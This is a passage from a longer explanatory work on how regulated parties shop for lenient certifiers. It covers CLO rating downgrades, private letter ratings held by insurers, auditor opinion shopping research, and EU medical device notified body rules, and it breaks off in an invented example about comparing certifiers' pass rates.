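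The pandemic tested how agencies treat CLOs they have already rated. *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?* (Griffin and Nickerson, 2020; final version 2023) examined 1,185 CLOs with $591 billion of debt. In March and April 2020, S&P downgraded 30 per cent of the loans in these pools and Moody's 26 per cent. The paper's simulations, based on S&P's method, implied that the agencies should then have downgraded about 27 per cent of the tranches. By August, each agency had downgraded only about 2 per cent of the tranches by value.

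Part of this gap comes from the way each side counts. Junior tranches, which suffered most of the downgrades, are small, so they make up a larger share of the number of tranches than of total value. S&P Global Ratings (2021) reported that it had lowered 478 of its US CLO ratings by the end of 2020, about 11 per cent of those outstanding. That figure covers a longer period and a different set of CLOs, but it suggests that the shortfall was much smaller than a comparison of 27 with 2 implies.

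The results for AAA tranches are harder to explain away. Moody's own guidance implied downgrades for about 9 per cent of them, but neither Moody's nor S&P downgraded any. Griffin and Nickerson also had monthly results from S&P's model for 394 CLOs. In June 2020, the AAA tranche failed the model's test in 12.5 per cent of the CLOs that reported a result, and in August it still failed in 8 per cent. S&P kept the AAA ratings, so it must have relied on something other than the model.

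The managers' trading explains part of the improvement. They sold weaker loans and bought loans with less time to run, which the models treat as safer. The researchers estimate that 18.8 per cent of the AAA tranches would have failed the test in August without such trading.

An agency has a commercial reason not to downgrade AAA tranches, because downgrades could reduce demand for new CLOs and therefore for new ratings. S&P had already faced a similar accusation in a case it settled with the US Department of Justice in 2015. The attorney general said S&P had admitted that executives complained that the company had not downgraded weak assets because it feared losing business. Min recalls the settlement in *During the Great Financial Crisis, Overly Optimistic Ratings Helped Kill the Market*, a report on the CLO study.

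But all the agencies benefit from a growing CLO market, so their reluctance to downgrade does not show that managers were playing one agency against another. The agencies may also have expected support from the Federal Reserve, whose announcements that spring had already raised corporate debt prices. Griffin and Nickerson accept that they cannot establish the motive.

A spokesman for Moody's told Min that its ratings came from a rigorous process and that AAA tranches had strong protections and were performing well. S&P had added qualitative factors to its CLO ratings in April 2020 and said it assessed each deal individually. S&P Global Ratings recorded only one CLO default in its global study of 2020, but central bank support could have rescued CLOs that deserved a lower rating, so one good year does not settle whether the agencies were right. The researchers also had commercial interests.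 Both did consulting work on credit ratings, and Griffin owned firms that investigated financial fraud.

Actuaries advising US insurance regulators have since analyzed the CLOs that US insurers hold and found that ratings contained substantial information about the risk of extreme losses, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Working Group Receives Progress Report From The American Academy Of Actuaries*. Senior tranches looked safe, but a junior tranche, especially a thin one, could go from small losses to very large ones as defaults increased.

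The regulators adopted new capital requirements in August 2026, to apply from the end of the year. One change requires life insurers to hold extra capital against some CLO tranches that make up 4 per cent or less of the deal and have a rating equivalent to BBB− or lower. According to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026), the extra charge is 11.77 percentage points before tax. On a $10 million holding at BBB−, a rating one notch higher could reduce required capital by almost $1.2 million. The rule better reflects the risk of thin tranches, but it also makes a lenient rating more valuable at the BBB− boundary.

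### Private ratings held by insurers

Dodd-Frank removed ratings from federal regulations, but the states, which regulate US insurers, still use ratings to set insurers' capital requirements. The states coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). One rating from a recognised agency is usually enough for a security to receive an NAIC risk designation. In 2024, more than 152,000 securities received a designation based on an agency's rating, according to Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026).

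A private letter rating goes only to the issuer and selected investors, but it can still determine how much capital an insurer must hold. Life insurers held $46 billion of privately rated bonds in 2018 and $481 billion in 2025, a rise from 1.5 to 12.2 per cent of their bonds. Swedroe's *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks* takes these figures from *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a June 2026 study by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi.

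S&P, Moody's and Fitch dominate public ratings, but KBRA, DBRS and Egan-Jones supply about 86 per cent of these private ratings. Egan-Jones's earlier investor-paid ratings seemed to make the established agencies stricter. Investors wanted those ratings to be accurate, but an insurer that buys a privately rated bond also gains from a generous rating.

Privately rated bonds meet most of the conditions that should make shopping profitable. Several agencies are available, one opinion is enough, outsiders cannot see the rating, and the buyer may need the grade more than the information. Insurers appear to respond to this incentive. In 2021 the NAIC replaced its six risk categories with 20, which raised some insurers' capital requirements more than others'. The insurers whose requirements rose most later bought more privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital.

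Li, Oh and Ricciardi used the records of 650 life insurers from 2018 to 2025 to compare bonds with the same grade. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely as publicly rated ones to be impaired within a year, meaning the insurer had to write them down because of credit losses. The gap also appeared between bonds from the same issuer. For issuers below investment grade, impairments were 4 to 7 percentage points more common among privately rated bonds. According to Swedroe, lowering every private rating by two notches would have raised insurers' required capital by an average of $4.5 billion a year between 2021 and 2025.

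Comparing bonds from the same company rules out many differences between companies, but the bonds can still differ in their collateral or in who gets paid first. Higher yields on privately rated bonds also would not prove that their ratings are inflated. Swedroe, in *Market Knows Best*, describes a September 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper in which Alejandro Drexler and Andy Polacek point out that part of the extra yield compensates investors for holding a bond that is hard to sell.

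The NAIC can make a more direct comparison, because its own Securities Valuation Office also assesses some bonds. In 2023, 109 securities moved from an office designation to a private letter rating. About 97 per cent received a better grade, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024), and the average improvement was 2.74 notches. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* gives the average as 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for larger ones.

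These securities may be only the ones for which shopping succeeded, since an insurer has little reason to replace a designation unless the new grade is better. Even honest agencies would then look generous. If insurers consulted one agency and moved only the bonds that gained, honest disagreement could produce an average gain of 2.74 notches only if the differences between the office's opinions and the agency's had a standard deviation of about 3.4 notches. The two would often have to disagree by more than a full letter grade on the same bond. A large gain would be easier to explain if insurers consulted several agencies, but doing so is a form of shopping.

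The NAIC withdrew the comparison after the industry objected. KBRA points out that the comparison covered only 109 of the 8,152 privately rated securities that insurers held. KBRA also accused Fitch of using the withdrawn figures to win business, by claiming that small agencies inflated ratings and that insurers would do better to use Fitch. According to The DESK, Fitch replied that NAIC studies from 2022 had reached similar conclusions and that it would update its analysis if the NAIC provided new data. Each agency was defending its own market, but KBRA's point about the sample is sound, and the figures cannot show how generous the average private rating is.

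Egan-Jones (2026) reports that its director of ratings, Caroline Ding, defended the firm's work at a conference it hosted in January 2026, saying that "consistency and rigor" preserved the quality of its ratings even in stressed markets. Public default records would be better evidence, but they are hard for outsiders to assemble when ratings are private.

In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that small rating agencies' commercial incentives could lead to inflated grades for private credit. The following month Colm Kelleher, chairman of UBS, said weak regulation of insurers was creating a systemic risk and compared insurers' use of small agencies to the shopping for ratings before 2008.

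### What insurance regulators changed in 2026

The NAIC gave its valuation office the power to challenge a rating. It approved the change in August 2024 and planned to begin in January 2026, but the start was delayed, according to KBRA's *Private Credit*. The NAIC's minutes show that the power was in operation by the summer of 2026.

If the office doubts a rating, it asks the insurer for documents and makes its own full assessment. It discusses the assessment with the insurer, which can bring in the issuer or the agency. A committee then decides the security's designation. According to the NAIC's brief, the office can ask to set the agency's rating aside only if its own assessment differs from that rating by at least three notches.

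That threshold protects agencies from disputes over reasonable differences of judgement, but it also leaves a lot of room for leniency. The average gap in the NAIC's withdrawn comparison was 2.74 notches, which would have been too small for the office to overturn a rating. An agency that knows the threshold can rate two notches more generously than the office without risking being overturned.

According to Mayer Brown, the office's staff had suggested in 2020 that two independent ratings be required and the lower one used. This would have made a single lenient rating much less useful, but one rating was still usually enough in 2026.

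The regulators have also drafted a framework for checking the agencies themselves. They would first identify the kinds of securities for which ratings matter most to insurers, then examine how past ratings performed, review a sample of individual ratings and discuss methods with the agency. Possible responses include putting an agency on a watch list or testing more of its ratings. The NAIC published a first draft in May 2026 and a revised one in October, with the aim of adopting it by the end of the year.

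The life insurers' trade body objected that the NAIC had not yet explained how it would group securities or what results would trigger action. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan*, rating agencies supported the plan's aim but wanted the NAIC to judge them on their governance and the performance of their ratings, rather than by comparing their ratings with one another's. Comparisons can penalise an agency that is right when its rivals are wrong, but they can also reveal a lenient agency before the bonds it rated default, whereas performance data accumulate slowly.

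Other critics feared that the states would be regulating rating agencies, a job federal law reserves to the SEC. The chair of the NAIC group replied that it would not dictate methods and only wanted to be a better-informed user of ratings. Under the October draft, agencies the NAIC already recognises would keep provisional acceptance for 36 months if they supplied data, still met the existing criteria and had no materially adverse findings in recent examinations by the SEC or another authority. An insurer unhappy with one recognised agency's rating could still look for a bond that another had rated more highly.

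## Opinion shopping and auditor switching in financial audits

Opinion shopping means changing auditor, or threatening to, to get a more favourable opinion. Researchers can look for it across thousands of US listed companies, because a company that changes its auditor has to announce the change and both auditors' opinions are public. By contrast, an insurer can replace one private rating with a more generous one without the public hearing of it.

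### Opinions that companies want to avoid

In a clean opinion, the auditor states that the company's accounts are fairly presented. The most common unfavourable opinion is a going-concern opinion, which adds a warning of substantial doubt about whether the company can stay in business. Less often, an auditor qualifies its opinion by objecting to one part of the accounts, or gives no opinion because it could not get enough evidence. Researchers usually group these three unfavourable outcomes as modified opinions.

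Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, examined 19,273 audit opinions on US companies from 1996 to 1998. Auditors had modified 1,321 of them, mostly because of going-concern problems. Only 11 were qualified opinions, and in 13 cases the auditor gave no opinion. Managers have good reason to avoid modified opinions, which tend to accompany falling share prices and can make it harder to raise money.

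A company can benefit from its power to dismiss an auditor without using it. Suppose an auditor is inclined to issue a going-concern warning, and the finance director mentions that two other firms have asked about taking over the audit. If the auditor then decides that the doubt about the company's survival is not quite substantial, the company gets a clean opinion and has no change of auditor to report. Safeguards that apply only when a company changes auditor do not cover this kind of catering.

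### What a US company must do when it changes auditor

The company must first report the change to the SEC on Form 8-K, a public notice. It has to disclose whether its board's audit committee approved the change, any modified opinion in the previous two years, and any disagreement with the auditor in that time or in the months since. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, notes that a disagreement is defined broadly, to include differences over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that might have affected the auditor's report. But in Lennox's sample, only 163 of the 828 companies that dismissed their auditors gave a reason, most often lower fees.

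The company must also ask the departing auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account of the change. If the auditor declines to write one, the company must disclose that too, according to SEC guidance (2008). Another SEC rule applies if, in the year of the change or the next one, the company treats a transaction similar to the disputed one in a way that the old auditor would apparently have rejected. The company must then disclose the original disagreement and the effect on its accounts.

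Before taking on a client, the new auditor is supposed to question the old one. These conversations are governed by *AS 2610*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. The old auditor needs the client's permission to answer fully. The ASB (2021), which writes standards for other US audits, proposed making new auditors ask specifically about fraud and suspected law-breaking, but kept the permission requirement. A client that refuses permission looks suspicious, but an auditor that badly wants the work can still take the client on. EU device law has separate rules for a similar problem, in which a manufacturer withdraws its application from a notified body.

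Professional standards also limit second opinions. Without limits, a company could ask several audit firms how they would treat a transaction and hire the one whose answer it liked best, much as bond issuers collect preliminary ratings. An accountant asked about a particular transaction should consult the company's current auditor before answering. If the company later hires that accountant, it may have to disclose the advice. Even without asking, a company can still learn a good deal about what an audit firm accepts from the published financial statements of the firm's other clients.

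### Why early studies found no benefit from switching

Chow and Rice (1982) found, in a random sample of SEC-registered companies, that companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion. Those that changed did not tend to get more clean opinions afterwards. Later US studies also found no general improvement, and some researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping*, thought it was wrong to compare a company's audit opinions before and after it switched auditors. If the company's finances are getting worse, its new auditor may give it the same bad opinion as last year, even though the old auditor would have been more likely to give one. Companies that keep their auditors also matter, because they may be staying to avoid a stricter one.

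An invented example shows how misleading the simpler comparisons can be. Suppose that 100 struggling companies change auditor and 100 healthy ones don't.

| | Chance of a modified opinion from the old auditor | Chance from a new auditor | Choice | Modified opinions received | Modified opinions after the opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 struggling companies | 70% | 50% | Change | 50 | 70 |
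| 100 healthy companies | 10% | 20% | Keep | 10 | 20 |
| All 200 | | | | 60 | 90 |

The 200 companies avoided 30 modified opinions through their choices, 20 by changing auditor and 10 by staying. But changing looks useless or even harmful, because companies that changed auditor received five times as many modified opinions as those that didn't. If the struggling companies had also received 50 modified opinions the year before, comparing their old and new opinions would show no improvement.

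Nobody can observe the opinion a company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about changing auditors, so Lennox estimated it. He used data on all companies, including those that kept their auditors, to estimate how the chance of a modified opinion depends on a company's finances, its previous opinion and whether it changes auditor. This gives each company two probabilities of a modified opinion, P₀ if it keeps its auditor and P₁ if it changes. He then tested whether companies were more likely to change when P₀ − P₁ was larger, as they would be if they were shopping successfully.

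Companies in the United Kingdom would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decisions about whether to switch auditors. Lennox's 2002 study applied the same method to the United States and found the same pattern. A new auditor was less likely than the old one to issue a modified opinion if the previous opinion had been modified, and more likely to issue one if the previous opinion had been clean.

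In 142 of the 828 US dismissals, or 17 per cent, the company could expect a better opinion from a new auditor. Changing auditors reduced these companies' chance of a modified opinion by an average of 18 percentage points. In the other 686 dismissals, the chance rose by 1.7 points. The average improvement across all 828 was therefore less than 2 points, which explains why the earlier studies missed the effect. An 18-point reduction for 142 companies means about 26 fewer modified opinions, which is small compared with the 1,321 that auditors issued.

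Lennox attributes these 142 dismissals to opinion shopping, but the estimates show only that the companies stood to gain. Some companies probably changed auditor to save money and got a better opinion by luck, but the timing suggests that luck doesn't explain every case. Half of these dismissals came less than a month before the end of the financial year or after it, when a company has a better idea of what its auditor will conclude. The median for the other dismissals was 85 days before the year-end.

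New auditors may also be lenient because they know less about the client. *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching* models an auditor that knows which of its clients are risky and quotes them higher fees. A rival without this knowledge quotes a lower fee, tends to win the risky clients and is then more likely to approve accounts that it shouldn't. Clients that switch get lower fees and better opinions, even though they weren't looking for a lenient auditor. Lennox (1998), in *Bankrupcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, found signs of both explanations in British data. Managers switched auditors to avoid qualified reports, and switching made reports less accurate because the new auditors were less well informed. Investors are misled in both cases, but a rule against compliant auditors won't help if the new auditor just lacks information.

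### Internal controls and local competition

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave companies another opinion to shop for by requiring auditors of larger US companies to also give an opinion on internal controls, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. An auditor that finds a "material weakness" must give an adverse opinion, but one that calls the same problem a "significant deficiency" need only tell managers and the audit committee. Deciding between the two takes a lot of judgement, so honest auditors may disagree and a lenient one can easily defend its choice.

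Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, applied Lennox's method to 11,361 annual observations from 2005 to 2011 of companies that started the year with one of the Big Four, the largest audit firms. The companies would have received adverse opinions on their internal controls more often if they had made different decisions about keeping or dismissing their auditors. The evidence was weaker without the companies that moved to firms outside the Big Four.

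Newton and colleagues also measured competition in each metropolitan area, for example by how close the nearest rival's share of audit fees was to the current auditor's. Using their main measure, they found opinion shopping only where competition was strong. With an alternative measure, they also found some in less competitive areas. Shopping was easier to detect among the 85 dismissals in the second half of the financial year than among the 237 in the first half.

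These findings support the pessimistic view of competition, but the wider evidence on audit is mixed. *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* lists several studies that link market concentration (fewer or more dominant firms) with higher fees and lower audit quality. As with New York's garages, areas with more competitors may differ in other ways.

Newton and colleagues found no shopping for going-concern opinions after Sarbanes-Oxley, but fewer than 1 per cent of their observations had such an opinion. *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion* looked at financially distressed companies, for which such an opinion is a real threat, and found that shopping had continued. The American Accounting Association, which published the study, reports that an estimated 57 per cent of the sample shopped. Of the shoppers, 16 per cent received a going-concern opinion,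 compared with 28 per cent of the rest.

The 57 per cent includes companies that kept an auditor who seemed less likely than a new one to issue the warning. Most companies keep their auditors every year, so the figure does not measure how many set out to avoid a warning. Auditors more often failed to warn of trouble at companies that had changed auditor to avoid a warning, but not at companies that had shopped by keeping theirs. This is some evidence that changing auditor does more harm than keeping a lenient one.

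### Changing the partner or office

A company seeking a better audit opinion may not need a new audit firm if it can get a new partner, the person in charge of its audit. In *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016) studied this in China, where companies disclose which partners audited them. They found that companies obtained better opinions by influencing the firm's decision to replace a partner. Clients that accounted for more of the firm's income were more successful. But in *Opinion-shopping*, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) found no such effect among partners in Spain, although Spanish companies did shop successfully between firms.

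US companies can also switch between offices of the same audit firm. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) found that companies avoided going-concern opinions this way between 2000 and 2017. But the companies that succeeded tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy and to choose offices that gave few false warnings, so they may have been avoiding mistaken opinions rather than deserved ones. Lennox's method can't distinguish the two because it estimates which auditor is more likely to give a warning, not which auditor is right.

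A new partner or office does not count as a change of auditor if the audit firm remains the same legal entity, so the company need not report it on Form 8-K.

### Shopping for higher profits

A company can also shop for an auditor that will give a clean opinion on more flattering accounts. DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Auditors*, tested this using changes in accounting estimates. Suppose a company buys a machine for $10 million and spreads the cost over five years. If it instead estimates that the machine will last ten years, the annual cost falls from $2 million to $1 million and profit rises by $1 million, although the machine is the same.

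The study found that managers were more likely to dismiss their auditor when doing so raised the chance of a profit-raising change in accounting estimates. These changes became larger and more frequent after dismissals. Companies that made them were more likely to correct their accounts later and to receive questions from the SEC about their estimates. Changes that reduced profits showed none of these patterns. If companies had just been reviewing all their estimates with a new auditor, both kinds of change should have increased.

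An earlier version, *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors* (DeFond, Zhang and Zhao, 2018), covered 1,809 changes of auditor from 2004 to 2015. The researchers counted only accounting changes that raised profit and were at managers' discretion. Companies made such changes in 2 per cent of years before they switched auditors and in about 4.5 per cent afterwards. The researchers could not tell whether the new auditors knew what they were allowing or were fooled because they didn't yet know the client.

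### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Public disclosure rules make changing auditors more costly. Lennox cites a 1982 study by Smith and Nichols, which found that share prices fell when a company disclosed a disagreement with its departing auditor. Managers who own shares therefore bear some of the cost. This cost may also help a strict auditor resist pressure, because it makes a threat of dismissal less believable. But all the US evidence of shopping comes from companies already subject to these rules, and none of it shows how much more shopping there would be without them.

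None of these studies isolates the effect of the departing auditor's letter, the duty to consult the old auditor or the limits on second opinions. The letter makes it harder for a company to misrepresent a dispute. Consulting the old auditor should help most when the new one lacks information, rather than when it is willing to go along with the company. But new auditors were already supposed to consult their predecessors when DeFond and colleagues found that profit-raising estimates were increasing.

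The evidence is better for giving independent directors a say. In Lennox's sample, audit committees approved 38 per cent of the dismissals he attributed to shopping and 65 per cent of the others. But the companies went ahead with all of these dismissals, and independent members were more likely to leave a committee that had disapproved. Sarbanes-Oxley later made audit committees directly responsible for appointing auditors. DeFond and colleagues found that strong corporate governance and a high-quality new auditor both limited shopping. Governance may explain only part of this effect, since well-governed companies may also have managers who are less inclined to shop.

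Forcing every company to change auditor periodically could make shopping harder to detect. The PCAOB considered this in 2011 and dropped the idea in 2013. Newton and colleagues quote a former head of Deloitte, who objected that companies could pass off a voluntary change as a mandatory one. The study of distressed companies went further, raising the possibility that regulators should intervene in the choice of the new auditor. This would stop the company from picking a lenient replacement, though the company could still press its current auditor.

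## EU rules on choosing and changing notified bodies

Under Regulation 2017/745, the main EU law on medical devices, a manufacturer that gives up on one notified body and tries another has to tell the new body, and the old body has to tell all the others, whereas a US company that changes its auditor has to announce it publicly. The regulation replaced the directives in force at the time of the fictitious hip.

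Suppose a company applies for a certificate for a new knee implant. After a year of questions, its notified body says the clinical evidence is too weak and it will probably refuse the certificate. The company thinks the body is being unreasonable and wants to try a different one.

### Trying another notified body

Article 53 of the regulation lets a manufacturer choose any notified body designated for its type of device, but the manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment. According to *Article 53*, a copy of the text on the compliance website Advisera, a body must inform all the other bodies through an electronic system if a manufacturer withdraws its application before the body decides. When the manufacturer applies elsewhere, it must declare any such withdrawal and provide information about any earlier refusal.

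The knee company therefore can't collect several verdicts at once and use the best, as bond issuers do with preliminary ratings. It has to try one body at a time, and the second should know about the first. In the earlier example of an unsafe implant and three bodies, the chance of approval was 27 per cent if the later bodies ignored earlier refusals. If each refusal made the next body half as likely to approve the implant, the chance would fall to about 17 per cent. The same caution would make approval less likely for a safe implant that the first body had wrongly refused.

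Article 53 lets the second body decide what to do with this information. It can ask the company for anything it needs for the assessment, presumably including the first body's objections, but the article doesn't require it to ask or to speak to the first body. A body that wants the work could note the earlier refusal and approve the implant anyway.

A company that expects a refusal may do better to withdraw its application first, and it can learn most of the first body's objections before it does. When it applies to a second body, it would have to provide information about a refused application, but for a withdrawn one it need only declare the withdrawal. The second body can't safely assume that the company expected a refusal, because manufacturers also withdraw for harmless reasons, such as dropping a product or finding a body with a shorter queue.

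A manufacturer whose implant is refused could also change it, or narrow the range of patients it is meant for, before applying to another notified body. If the changes answer the first body's objections, the refusal has had its intended effect. But the duty to report a refusal covers only "the same conformity assessment", and Article 53 doesn't define how much must change for an assessment to count as new. A company that had made trivial changes might argue that it had nothing to report.

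None of these duties applies until a manufacturer lodges an application. If Article 53 had been in force in 2012, it would not have covered 13 of the 14 approaches that undercover reporters made to notified bodies. The knee company could likewise have asked several bodies how they would treat its evidence before applying to the most encouraging one. Article 53 works best against manufacturers that learn only after applying that they have chosen a strict body.

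### What Eudamed records

Article 56 requires notified bodies to record in Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices, every certificate they refuse, suspend, withdraw or restrict. The public can see these entries. An annex to the regulation also requires bodies to record applications that they turn down at the outset or that manufacturers withdraw, and other notified bodies can see these. The entries partly provide the record that the UK House of Commons committee wanted in 2012, which would have included every approach a manufacturer made to a body, not only its applications.

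The Eudamed database was introduced in phases, according to Mondaq's *The EU Medical Device Shake‑Up*, and its module for notified bodies and certificates became compulsory only on 28 May 2026, five years after the regulation took effect. Until then, a notified body could not rely on Eudamed to check what a new client had declared about its past applications.

An entry in Eudamed alerts the second body to a refusal, but Article 56 doesn't require the first body to share the assessment that led to it. The second body may have to rely on the manufacturer for the details.

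There seem to be no published figures on how often a refused manufacturer gets its certificate from another body. In the Austrian institute's survey, notified bodies had refused about 3 per cent of applications, often because the device fell outside their designation. A manufacturer refused for that reason has to apply to another body, so many moves after a refusal are not shopping. Cases in which one body rejected the evidence and another accepted much the same file would be a clearer sign of it.

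Eudamed could eventually help researchers find such cases. Manufacturers of the riskiest devices have to give each model an identification code before they apply to a notified body, a rule the European Commission would keep in its reform. If records of refusals and certificates included this code, researchers could match them. They would still miss manufacturers that redesigned the device and gave it a new code. They would also miss those that withdrew their applications before being refused, unless they could see the withdrawal records too.

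### Moving a certificate, and moving a ship

A manufacturer that already has a certificate can move to another notified body under Article 58. It might do so because its current body has started asking awkward questions during routine surveillance, or to get a better price. The manufacturer and the new body must sign an agreement, which the old body joins "where practicable". The agreement sets out when the old certificates become invalid, when the new body takes over the assessment work, the last batch or serial number for which the old body is responsible, and how documents will be transferred. The old body withdraws its certificates on the date they become invalid.

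This makes it clear who is responsible for which devices. But the article doesn't require the manufacturer to resolve the old body's objections before switching.

EU law is stricter about ships. Classification societies, which are mostly private, inspect ships and certify that they are sound. Shipowners choose and pay them, so an owner facing an expensive repair has a reason to look for a society that won't insist on it. Under Regulation 391/2009, which governs the societies that the EU recognises, the old society must give the new one the ship's complete history, including overdue inspections and repairs. The new society can issue certificates only after the owner has completed those inspections and repairs, and the repairs must meet the old society's specifications. The main societies have similar rules in their own agreement on transfers.

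If the same rule applied to devices, the knee company would gain little by leaving, because its second notified body would have to enforce the first one's demands. But the rule would also make it hard for manufacturers to escape the first body's mistakes. That matters less for ships, since two inspectors will usually agree on whether someone has replaced a corroded plate, whereas competent reviewers can honestly disagree about whether a study of 80 patients is enough evidence for a new knee. A milder rule could require the new body to obtain the old one's objections and explain in writing why it thought the manufacturer had answered them.

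### Challenging a refusal

The knee company could also contest the refusal, first with the notified body and then in court. National law determines how. A judge can fairly easily decide whether the body followed its own procedures, but is less qualified to decide whether the clinical evidence was good enough. Even if the company won, its file might only go back to the same reviewers.

Changing notified bodies is also slow, because a new application for a high-risk device usually takes more than a year. If the knee were already on sale under the old rules, the company might miss the deadline for replacing its certificate. Long waits therefore weaken a manufacturer's threat to leave, but the threat will become more credible as waits shorten.

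In December 2025 the European Commission proposed letting a manufacturer or notified body take an unresolved dispute about an assessment to the national authority that supervises the body. The authority would have to decide within 90 days, and either side could still go to court. If the manufacturer was based in another member state, the authority would have to consult its counterpart there.

A decision in 90 days would give a manufacturer with a good case much less reason to switch bodies, but the procedure could also put pressure on strict bodies. The authority would report each dispute to the Commission, naming the parties, and supervisors would take the reports into account when monitoring the body. Manufacturers complain about refusals and demands for more evidence, not about easy approvals, so a strict body could accumulate many disputes while a lenient one had none. Supervisors would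 need to look at who won the disputes, and separately check the files of bodies that nobody complained about.

### The Commission's proposal

The dispute procedure is part of a wider plan to simplify the device rules. The Commission expects the plan to save more than €3 billion a year. The table compares the present rules with the parts of the plan that matter most for choosing a notified body.

| | Present rules | Proposal |
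|---|---|---|
| Fees | Each body sets its own and publishes a list | A Commission website links to the lists, and the Commission may set fees |
| Code of conduct | Team-NB has one for its members | One code binds every notified body |
| Supervision | Yearly national checks, with a full reassessment every five years | Yearly checks, with outside experts taking part at least every two years |
| Disputes over a device's risk class | The authority in the manufacturer's country decides | It decides after consulting other countries, and an expert panel if they disagree |
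| Length of certificates | Five years at most | Normally no expiry date |

Notified bodies quoted very different prices for the fictitious hip. Putting all the fee lists in one place would make it easier for supervisors to notice a body that charges too little to do the work properly, but also for manufacturers to find that body.

Setting the fees centrally would be a much bigger change. The European Commission wants this power partly to prevent "excessively high fees", although it would also have to consider the need for high standards of quality and safety. Evidence from other markets suggests that fixed fees don't protect standards by themselves. New York's garages competed on leniency when the state limited their prices. Gujarat's auditors reported more honestly under a flat fee, but the factories had also lost their choice of auditor. Under the proposal, device manufacturers would still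 choose their notified bodies, much as New York's drivers chose their garages. Setting the fee below the cost of a careful assessment would make things worse.

Small manufacturers would get a discount of 25 or 50 per cent on the notified body's fee, depending on their size, and could delay payment until the body had finished the assessment. They would owe the fee whatever the result. But a start-up with a single product may be unable to pay if the body refuses to certify that product, so the body's income could still depend on approval.

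The joint assessments are probably the strongest safeguard in the plan. A team from the national authority, the Commission and usually another member state would assess each notified body, auditing it on site where necessary. The team would review a sample of the body's files, on site or remotely, especially the clinical evidence. If another body had approved the knee implant on evidence that the first rejected, the team might find the file. As with the repeated readings in Gujarat, a certifier would know that somebody might redo part of its work, though the team would examine the paperwork and not the implants. The national authority would have to suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation of a body that no longer met the requirements.

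A lower risk class means fewer checks, so a manufacturer gains from choosing a notified body that accepts its view of the class. An outside decision on the class would remove this reason to shop around. The authority in the manufacturer's own country might be sympathetic to a local employer, but other countries could object and send the question to an expert panel. The authority would have to give the panel's opinion "utmost consideration" and publish the decision. Another notified body would then find it hard to accept a lower class for the same device.

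Other parts of the plan would reduce checking. Notified bodies would make unannounced factory inspections only when they had a specific reason, and could replace some visits with remote audits. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, although bodies would still review them periodically. This would spare manufacturers the repeated cost of renewal, but it would also let a certificate from a lenient body last longer without a renewal decision.

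The Commission's summary of its amendments lists no change to Article 53's rules on withdrawals and refusals. But the proposal would give manufacturers and notified bodies a legal basis for "structured dialogue" before and after an application. In July 2026 Oliver Schenk, the member of the European Parliament leading work on the reform, proposed mentioning pre-submission consultations explicitly, according to Mondaq. Such talks could reduce the number of incomplete applications, but they would also make it easier for manufacturers to sound out several bodies before any duty to report begins. Recording the consultations in Eudamed would let other bodies see them without discouraging manufacturers from asking for advice.

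### Objections and the committee vote

The notified bodies want more central coordination but object to some of the cuts in checking. About 50 of their experts contributed to Team-NB's *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules* (2026), which calls for the reform to keep preventive safeguards throughout a device's life. It recommends rewarding good compliance instead of reacting to failures. It also proposes a new office to run the system's administration, including scheduling joint assessments, while the Commission and member states would keep the power to decide.

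Team-NB also wants notified bodies' employees to be able to sit on the expert panels, including the one that would advise on risk class. These employees know the subject well, and Team-NB would exclude them from cases involving devices that their own employer had assessed. But those still eligible to hear a case would work for competitors of the notified body in the dispute. They might side with the manufacturer in the hope of gaining a client, or with the notified body because a stricter rule would bring all notified bodies more work. Current Commission rules bar panel advisers from having financial interests in a notified body.

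The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, said the same day that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety. It warned that fewer independent checks, together with exemptions from the EU's AI Act, could create new risks for patients. Testing organisations earn money from these checks, so they would lose business as well as influence if there were fewer.

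The committee wants notified bodies to use common templates and align their practices, which would leave manufacturers with smaller differences to exploit. It also wants them to rely more on earlier assessments and audits, including those from other member states, instead of asking for new documents. Calea Europeană doesn't report any distinction between favourable and unfavourable assessments. If a second body reused the first one's objections to the knee implant, the company would gain less by switching. But if bodies mainly reused approvals, a manufacturer could get a certificate from a lenient body and then take it to a more respected one, which would have less reason to re-examine the evidence. The full Parliament was due to vote on the position between 14 and 17 December, before negotiating the final law with the member states.

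## How to measure which certifier is stricter

Manufacturers with weak products have a reason to avoid strict notified bodies, so a strict body can approve a larger share of its applications than a lenient one. Supervisors looking for lenient bodies could therefore be misled by approval rates.

In an invented example, 400 manufacturers need a certificate, and half have weak products. Certifier A is stricter than certifier B with both strong and weak products. Most manufacturers with weak products know this and go to B.

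| | Certifier A | Certifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong products it would approve | 90% | 95% |
| Weak products it would approve | 20% | 50% |
| Strong products received | 180 | 20 |
| Weak products received | 20 | 180 |
| Actual pass rate | 83% | 54.5% |
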